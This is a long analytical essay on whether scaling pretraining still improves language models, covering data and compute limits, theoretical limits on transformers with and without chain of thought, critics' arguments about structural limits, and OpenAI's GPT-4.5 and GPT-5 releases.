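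Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that error falls as a power law in compute, which experiments could refute. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge as error falls, which they consider unfalsifiable because nobody specifies which abilities will emerge or when. Ord accepts the weak hypothesis. But a sceptic who predicts only that the next fall in loss will bring "little" is also making a claim that could fit almost any result.

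### What the money buys in working programs

Scores on a useful task avoid some of this difficulty. Andrew Lohn's *Scaling AI* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), converts the curve OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's programming results into dollars and success rates. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, as the paper assumes, a $10 million model would write a correct program about 64% of the time and a $100 million model about 74%. Extending the curve gives about 80% for $1 billion and just over 91% for $1 trillion. Spending ten thousand times GPT-4's budget would thus eliminate about two-thirds of its failures.

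A system that adapted GPT-4 without training a larger model had already done better for much less money, setting the record of 94.4% on the same problems. This is some evidence against the view that pretraining drives progress in practice, but it comes from only one set of programming problems, and the trillion-dollar figure assumes the prices and methods of 2023.

Lohn also thought that the rising cost was already putting developers off. The gaps between successive GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and growth in the compute of the largest runs seemed to be slowing. This view turned out to be wrong, or at least premature. Companies kept paying for larger runs despite diminishing returns on a test, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year.

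### Better recipes instead of bigger models

The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes further than Ord, arguing in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. She cites small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Dubach notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

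These comparisons are of parameter counts, not compute. Llama-3 8B was trained on so much text that pretraining took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than for Chinchilla, which is nearly nine times larger. Falcon's developers reported training it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about five times the compute of Llama-3 8B. Better data and methods therefore made up for a roughly fivefold shortage of compute, much smaller than the 22-fold difference in parameters suggests.

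Epoch AI gives two reasons why small models have become so good. Developers train them on extra text to save on running costs, so training compute can grow while size stays the same. They also use distillation, which trains a small model to match the performance of a larger one. A distilled model is weak evidence against scale, because somebody had to train the large model first. And if a better training recipe improves results at every level of compute, developers who use it can still gain by adding compute. Hooker's cases are good evidence against judging a model by its size, but they don't show that extra compute has stopped helping.

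Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry more weight with many people because he helped to start the era of scaling. He co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company betting on new research. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now going back to research "just with big computers". He said companies had liked pretraining as a low-risk investment because they knew that more data and compute in the same recipe would bring some improvement, whereas research might bring none.

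Sutskever gave two reasons for the change. Data is finite, and compute is already so large that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform everything, although it would make a difference. With the refitted constants, that increase would remove about 56% of the remaining reducible loss. His view therefore implies that a model could close more than half the remaining gap to a perfect predictor of text and still lack something essential, which he thinks is the ability to generalise as people do. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows far less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the same mistakes.

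He later clarified that current methods would keep improving models without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He is a well-placed researcher, but he offered no measurement to support this forecast. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and describes the opposing view as a hunch that such a crude strategy can't produce superintelligence.

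### How much text is left

The limit on data is easier to estimate. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for the quality of the text and for training on it several times. The paper projected that developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), depending on how they train their models. At about 20 tokens per parameter, there is enough text for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, projected for 2028. Developers who train small models on five times as much text per parameter would run out a year earlier. More recent coverage, such as that of Silicon Canals, still relies on this estimate.

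Estimates like this have changed before. In 2022 the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated supply of usable text about fivefold. They also found that models could benefit from training on the same text more than once, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

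If the stock of text runs out at 300 trillion tokens, the data penalty in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues stays at about 0.01 nats with the refitted constants, or 0.04 with the original ones, and only the size penalty can still fall. The two penalties are about equal when a developer divides compute well between model size and data, so even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of the remaining reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss normally takes 49 to 91 times as much compute. This is close to the result of a simulation by Villalobos and colleagues, in which growing the model on a fixed stock of text gave the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute before progress levelled off.

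Training text may run out sooner for mixture-of-experts models, an architecture that many large models now use. Each token passes through only a small part of the network, which saves compute, but the best training runs then need more text for each parameter in use. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a forum analysis of chips and budgets, estimates that a model using one thirty-second of its parameters at a time would need about 1,400 trillion tokens for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Villalobos and colleagues had thought 300 trillion roughly enough for the same compute.

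Nesov suggests that 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times might serve as training data, though probably not well. In the experiments he cites, which used datasets of fewer than a trillion tokens, up to about five passes over a text were nearly as good as new text, and up to about fifteen still helped somewhat. A commenter on the post objects that a very large corpus already repeats itself, because it explains the same equation in twenty different ways, so further passes might help less. Another replies that some things come up only once in a hundred billion tokens and others once in a trillion, so more text gives a model more chances to learn the rarest of them. Michaud and colleagues expressed the same idea mathematically, with skills learned in order of frequency, and it explains why returns continue but shrink.

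Developers can also have models write new training text. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought that such synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. The newsletter AI Snake Oil makes a similar point about self-play, in which a system generates its own practice. According to the newsletter, self-play suits Go, where the rules contain everything that matters, and may suit programming, but few other domains are likely to benefit as much. Villalobos and colleagues nonetheless expect developers to find ways around the data shortage, because companies have a strong incentive to spend more on data, which gets far less money than compute.

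According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months, convinced that models generalise poorly because existing datasets barely represent most economically important skills. Even a complete record of how an expert did a job leaves out what would have happened if the expert had chosen differently. Ho expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on collecting better data, though his new company sells datasets and so he has an interest in that prediction. If he is right about existing datasets, a developer could double the web text in a corpus and add almost nothing about how to run a clinical trial or manage a difficult supplier.

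### How far compute can still grow

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, and that the largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The growth estimate covers training in general, not just pretraining. Sutskever told Patel that, from what people were posting online, laboratories were already spending more compute on RL than on pretraining. If so, pretraining compute may have grown more slowly than the total.

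Part of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs, and this part will probably end first. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and developers would reach that limit around 2027 on current trends (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth becomes about 3.6-fold. This is close to Nesov's estimate, based on the size of chip clusters, that the computing power of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year.

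Chip supply is the next constraint. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by about 2.5 times a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can increase their compute faster than that for a while because they used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But their share can't keep rising for many years, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production once they hold most of the world's AI compute.

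Scaling also requires buildings and electricity. The record for computing power on a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Cottier expects no site to be much larger than the current record holder, Colossus 2, until the second half of 2027, after which growth should return to trend. Developers could work around this delay by spreading a training run over several sites. According to a summary of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reprinted by Human Progress, if the paper's trend continues, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

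Money may be the tightest limit. Nesov estimates that a training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. If the trend continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks can't happen unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. The 2028 system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, some 2,000 times GPT-4's compute. If budgets then stopped rising, compute would grow only through cheaper chips, at about 1.4 times a year, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

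| Annual growth in compute | What would limit it to this rate | Time to gain a factor of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | Nothing: the trend since 2020 continues | 2.4 years |
| 3.6× | Runs stop getting longer | 3.1 years |
| 2.5× | Growth depends on total chip production | 4.3 years |
| 1.4× | Budgets stop rising | 12 years |

A factor of 50 is roughly what it takes to halve the reducible loss, provided there is enough text.

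Nesov's date for the slowdown depends heavily on investors, who have so far funded rapid growth in spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch's data. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to overtake their combined operating cash flow in the same quarter, so further growth increasingly means borrowing or raising new capital.

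Readers of Nesov's post challenged his slow growth rate for the 2030s. One calculated growth of about 1.56 times a year from chip production and hardware improvements, partly because chipmakers' large profit margins would shrink if demand stopped surging. Nesov answered that removing the margins would save less than three of the 22 years. Another reader expected AI progress to slow two or three years after compute growth does, since developers take time to learn to use their largest systems well. The figure of 5 × 10²⁸ operations is an extrapolation that depends on somebody paying for it, not a firm forecast.

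### What more pretraining would do for agents

Suppose that pretraining keeps growing while post-training and the harness stay as they are. A rough calculation shows what diminishing returns would then mean for long tasks. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord describes a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If the failure rate is $\lambda$ per minute, the agent completes a task of $t$ minutes with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and it succeeds half the time at

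$$t_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

A model with a constant failure rate of 1% per minute has a 50% chance of completing a 69-minute task. If the failure rate falls in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling that task length to 138 minutes takes 49 to 91 times the pretraining compute. Reaching that much compute would take about two and a half to three years if compute grows fivefold a year, and more than a decade if it grows 1.4-fold a year.

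The agent would also cost more to run. Lohn calculates that the cost of running a model rises with the square root of its training cost, if developers follow the Chinchilla rule. The larger model would therefore cost seven to ten times as much per token on the same hardware, and a task twice as long would need about twice as many tokens. Developers could reduce the cost per token by training a smaller model on more text, but they would then run out of text sooner.

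Nobody has established that failure rates fall in proportion to loss, and people who expect better prediction to produce new abilities would reject that assumption. An agent that became able to notice its own mistakes could fail far less often after a small improvement in loss. Researchers could test the assumption by giving base models from successive generations the same post-training and harness, then measuring how long a task each can complete. If that length doubled with every few-fold increase in compute, failure rates would not be proportional to loss, and further pretraining would help much more than the loss curve suggests.

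Ho's argument implies that progress would also be uneven, with agents improving most at work that leaves a full written record, such as programming, and least at work where people don't record their reasons. Nesov raises the possibility that RL mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. He thinks the next comparable advance could take decades if that is true and if models pretrained at the scale expected around 2030, with easy improvements to their harnesses, still fall short of the crucial thresholds.

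## The case that some limits are structural

Some researchers think that no amount of spending on pretraining would enable language models to do certain tasks, because of how the network computes or how it learns. The best-supported argument is a theorem about how much a model can compute before it produces its next token. The arguments about learning cover more of what people want from these models, but they are much harder to settle.

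### A fixed number of steps per token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes something new for every position in the text, using the previous layer's output for that position and earlier ones. It processes all positions at the same time, which is why transformers train so efficiently on thousands of chips. A model with 80 layers takes 80 steps in sequence to produce a token, whether the prompt is ten words long or ten thousand, because the extra work for a longer prompt is done in parallel.

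Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each line of a list says how to rearrange them. One line might move the first cup to third place, the third to fourth and the fourth to first. To find the final order, a person would go down the list and keep track of the current order. A team could work faster by merging each pair of adjacent lines into a single rearrangement, which halves the list in each round. A list of 1,024 lines then takes ten rounds, and one of 2,048 takes eleven. The number of rounds grows slowly as the list gets longer, but a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

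In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on transformers that answer immediately. If the numbers inside such a transformer have limited precision, with a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, however long the input, and with a total number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate can read any number of inputs and test whether all of them, any of them, or more than a given number are on. The proof shows that circuits of this kind can simulate each layer of a transformer, so they can also simulate a fixed stack of layers.

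TC⁰ includes multiplication and long sums. A circuit can add many numbers at once because their order doesn't matter. A shortcut also exists for the cups if there are four or fewer. For five cups, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986 about NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and whose circuits may get deeper as the logarithm of the input's length. Barrington showed that a shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC¹ into a problem about rearranging five things. A shortcut for five cups would therefore put every problem in NC¹ into TC⁰, making the two classes the same. Complexity theorists widely believe that the classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

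If the theorists are right, no setting of a transformer's parameters lets it give the final order in a single pass for lists of every length. Pretraining only changes the parameters, so no amount of it would remove this limit. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that any architecture parallel enough to train at massive scale will have similar limits, which would make this a weakness of scaling itself.

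### How far more layers would go

The theorem applies only to inputs above some length, which it doesn't specify. Developers also tend to add layers when they build a larger model. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, therefore calculated how long an input a model can handle at a given depth. For problems like the cups, 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for about 440,000. Every four extra layers double the length, much as each extra round did for the team merging lines in pairs. Widening the layers is far less effective, because the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input's length. Adding depth could therefore push this particular limit beyond most practical inputs.

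These figures describe networks with ideal parameters, which training may not find. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an equally hard version of the cup problem that uses only 60 of the possible rearrangements. The networks had to answer in one pass, but in training they received the correct running result at every position. Those with two layers tracked about 8 rearrangements, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110.

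The same team then described the problem in words to Qwen3 models, open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When the models had to answer without a chain of thought, none got more than 3% right, even for lists of only four rearrangements, where guessing would get 1.7%. The team presents this as the drop to chance that its theory predicts. But the models did just as badly on two easier variants that lie inside TC⁰, and a network with dozens of layers should be able to handle four rearrangements. The failure therefore looks more like a gap in what the models had learned than a limit of their architecture.

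### Writing the steps down

The 2022 theorem covers only models that answer immediately. When a model instead generates intermediate text, each new token is fed back into the first layer, so the next pass can build on the result of the last. In the cups example, the model can write down the order of the cups after each line of the list. Each pass then only has to apply one rearrangement to a known order, which is easy.

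Li and colleagues proved that a chain of $T$ tokens is enough for a model to compute any circuit with $T$ gates, however deep it is. The circuit's gates can be numbered so that each one reads only from earlier gates, and the model writes the output of one gate per token. The model's encoding of its position in the text determines which kind of gate comes next and which two earlier results feed into it. The attention mechanism, by which positions read one another, fetches those two results, and the rest of the layer combines them.

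A very short chain of thought adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. If the chain has only about $\log n$ tokens for an input of length $n$, the number of possible chains grows only as a power of $n$. A shallow circuit could try them all in parallel and keep the one in which each token is what the model would produce after the tokens before it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how a transformer's computational power grows with the length of the chain.

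| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most what a program can do with about log *n* bits of memory |
| About *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cups |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly what a conventional program can do in polynomial time |

With no limit on the chain, transformers can simulate any computer program, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

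Small trained models behave as the theory predicts. When Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose rearrangements of five things without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate for guessing one number out of five. With a chain, the models solved the problem. The chain also provides correct intermediate answers during training, which might have explained the gain. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate answers but did not feed those answers back as input. These models did much worse than those with a chain, especially when they had few layers.

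He and colleagues got perfect accuracy on lists of 128 rearrangements from models that wrote down every intermediate result. When they replaced the finished chain of results with meaningless filler before the model answered, accuracy fell to the guessing rate, including in models trained with RL. Models that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, never did better than guessing.

They tried the same replacement on reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the models scored between 13% and 33% without their chains, and the largest model scored highest. The chains added another 52 to 60 percentage points, a gain that didn't clearly shrink or grow with model size. This shows that the models relied on their chains, but it doesn't show that the problems required them. Nobody knows how many competition problems are inherently serial,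 and a model trained to think at length may never have learned to answer some of them quickly.

The formal argument supports the conclusion that scaling pretraining cannot enable models to solve long serial problems without a chain of thought, provided the standard conjecture holds. It settles little about the wider question, because in ordinary use models write as much as they need. A base model that writes intermediate steps can in principle compute whatever a program can. But the proofs only show that suitable parameters exist, not that predicting text, or any later training, would find them. A chain whose length grows as a high power of the input length would also take too much computation to run. And a chain does not remove the difficulty of problems that are hard for every computer. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 list of problems outside TC⁰ includes general forms of planning and logical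 satisfiability, for which nobody knows a fast program.

### Learning a rule or matching a pattern

A model that can write out its steps must still get them right. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) argues that transformers mostly work through a task by recognising pieces of the calculation that resemble pieces in their training data and joining them together, rather than by learning the procedure behind the task.

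Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks that can be made harder in measured steps: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and its accuracy fell to near zero on larger problems. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but did much worse on larger ones. Fine-tuning it on fully worked solutions had the same result. The team also trained far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, spending about $50,000 on the version without worked solutions, but this didn't help either.

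Models often got the first and last digits of a product right while getting the whole product wrong. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, so the models had learned correlations that predict these digits without the full calculation.

Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the architecture's fixed depth can't explain this failure. Dziri and colleagues mainly blame the training objective, because they conclude that training a model to imitate correct text, even text that shows every step, doesn't produce a systematic method. They also suspect that generating one token at a time contributes, since an early mistake spoils everything that follows. Their result is a problem for Gwern's argument that as a table of examples grows, the general rule eventually becomes simpler to learn. GPT-3 still had not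 switched to the rule after 1.8 million examples. But they fine-tuned only one large model, so they could not see whether more pretraining would have changed the outcome. They also trained it only to copy correct solutions and never rewarded it for finding and fixing its own mistakes.

Later models trained to reason still had some of this weakness. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of the rearrangement problems with four steps, 29% of those with eight, and no more than 7.5% of longer ones. If errors at each step were independent, the first two figures would imply that the model got 86% to 89% of steps right. In theory, a chain of thought this long is more than enough to solve the problems, so the errors come from what the model learned. However, Qwen3-32B was well behind the best models by the time of the test, and the problems required it to look up results in long tables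 written out in words.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many of them come with proofs written for Lean, a program that checks every inference mechanically. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI accepts that results without such a proof could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check whether the formal statement means what the manuscript claims.

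Lean rejects a proof if any step is invalid, so a correct proof of a new theorem is hard to explain as familiar pieces stitched together. The verified results are therefore strong evidence that language models can compose long sequences of steps on unfamiliar problems. They are weaker evidence of how reliably models do this, because a collection of successes leaves out the failed attempts. The results also come from a fully trained system, so if the ability came from RL, Dziri and colleagues could still be right about imitation.

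### What the impossibility proofs prove

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue much more broadly that no amount of scaling will eliminate false statements, poor reasoning, loss of information in long texts and other failures. They begin with four theorems about false statements.

The proof of the first theorem numbers all possible models and questions, then defines the true answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The second theorem is that every model is wrong infinitely often. Its printed proof assigns question $k$ to model number $k \bmod (k+1)$, which always equals $k$, so each model still gets only one question. An ordering that returns to every model infinitely often would repair the proof.

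The third theorem uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. A model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes on it, because if there were only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a lookup table and have the program Turing proved impossible. The fourth theorem concerns facts with no pattern, like the results of coin flips. A model can't work out one such fact from another, so the number of training examples it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of facts.

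These limits apply to every computer program, and Mohsin and colleagues call them independent of architecture and training method. A system with a different architecture or hand-written logic would have the same limits, so they are no reason to prefer it to a larger language model. They also don't show that a model will fail at anything useful. In the first proof, the "truth" is defined purely to contradict the models. An agent can repair a faulty invoice program without being able to decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. The fourth theorem is more relevant in practice, because it implies that extra pretraining helps with arbitrary facts only if the extra text contains them.

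Mohsin and colleagues base their claim about reasoning on the training objective, and none of their four theorems establishes it. They say that next-token training rewards text that is locally coherent rather than text that follows logically, and that models therefore complete familiar patterns instead of drawing inferences. If Gwern is right about prediction, the objective does reward some logic, and the dispute is over how much. Mohsin and colleagues also blame the lack of any part of the training signal that targets reasoning directly, but RL on problems with checkable answers provides something close to that. If they are right, their argument is a reason to spend more on post-training, but not to give up on language models.

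### World models and the catalogue of failures

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks developers need to change more than the training signal. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before leaving Meta, according to Transformer. His start-up, AMI Labs, is building world models, systems that learn from video and other observations what effects actions have.

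LeCun's objection concerns the objective, the data and the architecture together. A language model has to predict the exact next token. His alternative, called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses an observation into an abstract summary and predicts the summary of what comes next, so it can ignore details that don't matter, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. He also wants a second system that acts, observes the results and learns from them. An agent could then try out a plan on its internal model before carrying it out. A robot controlled by Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects on command that it had not seen before, although planning of this kind works only for fairly short, specific tasks so far. (LeCun also argues that errors compound over long outputs, which is a matter for long-horizon benchmarks.)

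Sutskever's point that people learn from far less data also holds for driving. A reporter for Transformer learned to drive with about 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's driving system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Because Waymo's system is not a language model and learns from acting in the world, the gap is not specific to text prediction, and replacing text with experience doesn't automatically close it. Language models can also predict consequences, at least for software. For example, a coding agent can work out that changing one function will alter a tax report. The mathematics results are barely relevant to LeCun's argument, because proofs don't depend on knowing how physical objects behave. A better test would be whether language models keep improving at physical tasks that people rarely describe in words.

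The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inferences or represent causes, and he maintains that position in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*. He argues that the problem is architectural and wants researchers to work on alternatives to language models. As evidence he cites a review from Caltech and Stanford, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), and discloses that one of its authors once worked at his company. The review groups published failures into informal reasoning (based on intuition), formal reasoning (based on logic) and embodied reasoning (about the physical world).

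Marcus treats the breadth of the list as a sign that enormous spending has not solved the problem. But a list of failures can't show how often models fail overall or whether larger ones fail less, and a list of emergent abilities has the same weakness in reverse. Marcus's original claim about logic no longer holds in its strong form, because a Lean proof consists entirely of logical inferences. This evidence affects his point about causes less.

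### Where new axioms come from

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are incapable of abduction, the invention of a new hypothesis to explain something surprising. His example of abduction is Einstein's theory of general relativity. He accepts that language models can learn patterns from data and are rapidly mastering proof.

When Einstein started work on gravity in 1907, Newton's theory fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and so no reason to rebuild the concepts of space and time. Einstein couldn't have deduced his axioms either, because axioms are where deduction starts. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed a third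 kind of thinking, and managed it by imagining physical experiences, such as acceleration feeling the same as gravity.

Zahavy thinks a modern model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly have derived the final equations and caught the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. They had found the right mathematical object in 1912 and 1913 but rejected it because they wrongly believed it contradicted Newton's law in weak gravity.

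This challenges the strongest part of Gwern's argument. Gwern expects the last small errors to force a model to learn the deepest ideas, whereas Zahavy describes a case in which the errors were too small to do so. But language models train on what people write rather than on planetary orbits, and physicists were writing about the conflict between Newton's instantaneous gravity and the new theories of fields. Zahavy grants that a model could spot that conflict, but whether it could choose the right new axioms to resolve it remains in dispute.

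Zahavy calls models "structurally incapable" of this, but his argument doesn't depend on the structure of transformers. With a long enough chain of thought, transformers can run any program, so if a program can do abduction, some set of parameters would let a transformer do it. He proposes grounding language in simulations of the physical world, so his claim is mainly about training data. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) objects that this explanation doesn't fit Max Planck's work. Planck introduced the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts because a formula for radiation required it, and no bodily experience suggested it. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) summarises another reply, that the jump is several different abilities, which researchers should test separately.

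The October 2026 manuscripts don't refute Zahavy, because he counts proving theorems from accepted axioms as deduction, but they make the boundary between deduction and forming hypotheses harder to draw. Mathematicians often have to guess an intermediate statement or invent a new object before they can prove anything, and such a guess looks a lot like a hypothesis. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) places discoveries among conjectures that the data makes plausible but doesn't settle, and derives a bound on the ratio of true to false conjectures that a model can be expected to produce. In mathematics, Lean can sort these automatically, while in physics the sorting may take years of experiments. A model could therefore be equally good at guessing in both fields and still look far more creative in mathematics.

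A direct test would be to pretrain a model only on text from before 1907 and ask it to resolve the conflict that Einstein saw. Success would be strong evidence against Zahavy's argument, but a failure would be harder to interpret because far less text survives from that period than a modern model trains on.

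## What happened when laboratories scaled pretraining, 2023 to 2026

Laboratories rarely scale compute while keeping everything else the same, so their ordinary releases are the closest thing to an experiment on scaling. OpenAI's are the most useful. In 2025 the company released a model with much more pretraining but no reasoning training, then one with less pretraining that was trained to reason. In November 2026 it published the losses of its base models going back to GPT-3.5.

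### GPT-4.5, a larger base model without reasoning training

In late 2024, journalists declared in headlines that scaling was dead. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies reportedly no longer saw enough return on larger pretraining runs to keep increasing them at the same pace. An insufficient return on spending doesn't imply that the loss had stopped falling.

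In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a model it had hinted at for more than a year under the name Orion. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* puts its training compute at ten times GPT-4's. In the system card published with the release, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest and most knowledgeable model and said it wrote better than earlier ones, but conceded that it "does not introduce net-new frontier capabilities". The first version of the card also said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, a statement OpenAI later removed.

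GPT-4.5 did worse on benchmarks than reasoning models released months earlier, including OpenAI's own o1 series. Those models were strongest on the science, mathematics and programming tests that most companies publish. GPT-4.5 was also slow and expensive. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens, which The Algorithmic Bridge calculates was 150 to 300 times the price of DeepSeek V3, and said at launch that it might stop offering the model to developers. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

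The comparison with o1 is a poor test of pretraining, because o1 had reasoning training and GPT-4.5 didn't. But it was relevant to OpenAI's budget. Training a smaller model to reason had improved results in mathematics and code more than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute had, and the smaller model was much cheaper to run.

For the question of what pretraining can do by itself, GPT-4.5 is better compared with GPT-4. GPT-4.5 knew more and wrote better than its predecessors, but by OpenAI's own description it had no new kinds of ability. This is evidence against the view that more pretraining keeps producing new abilities, but only mild evidence, because a tenfold increase in compute is small compared with earlier releases. Ord estimated that compute grew about 70-fold at each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and on a logarithmic scale a tenfold increase is only a little more than half of such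 a step. On Kaplan's curve, it would lower loss by at most about 11%.

The Algorithmic Bridge argued at the time that most people were judging GPT-4.5 by the wrong standard. It said OpenAI had made the model to give later ones a better starting point, and that its value would appear once the company applied reasoning training to it or used it to teach smaller models. Many AI researchers believe that reasoning training failed earlier because the base models were too weak, and began to work in 2024 because they had become good enough. If so, a better base model might make the next round of reasoning training more effective.

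OpenAI never released a model that it identified as GPT-4.5 with reasoning training added, so this prediction has had no clean public test. The company may have used GPT-4.5 to generate training data or to teach smaller models. If so, GPT-4.5 contributed to those models' scores, but the scores alone don't show how much.

### GPT-5 improved with less pretraining

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each earlier version of GPT had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and continuing the pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. This is an outside estimate, but Epoch gives practical reasons for it.

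A shortage of chips was one obstacle to larger pretraining runs. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have used about half of them for three months. By one estimate, 44% of the company's compute was already going to inference. You thinks such a run would have been "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips for the experiments it uses to choose a training recipe. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have taken about 800,000 chips, more than the company had. OpenAI would also have had to put them all in one place or coordinate training across several sites, which is less efficient.

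The other reason was that reasoning training offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. OpenAI could have waited another year for the computing power to train a much larger model, but competitors were releasing better models every few months. Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead and was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". He meant that early improvements from reasoning training were cheap, but further gains would eventually cost as much as those from pretraining. Epoch's researchers likewise expected that post-training compute could not keep growing at its 2025 rate for much more than a year.

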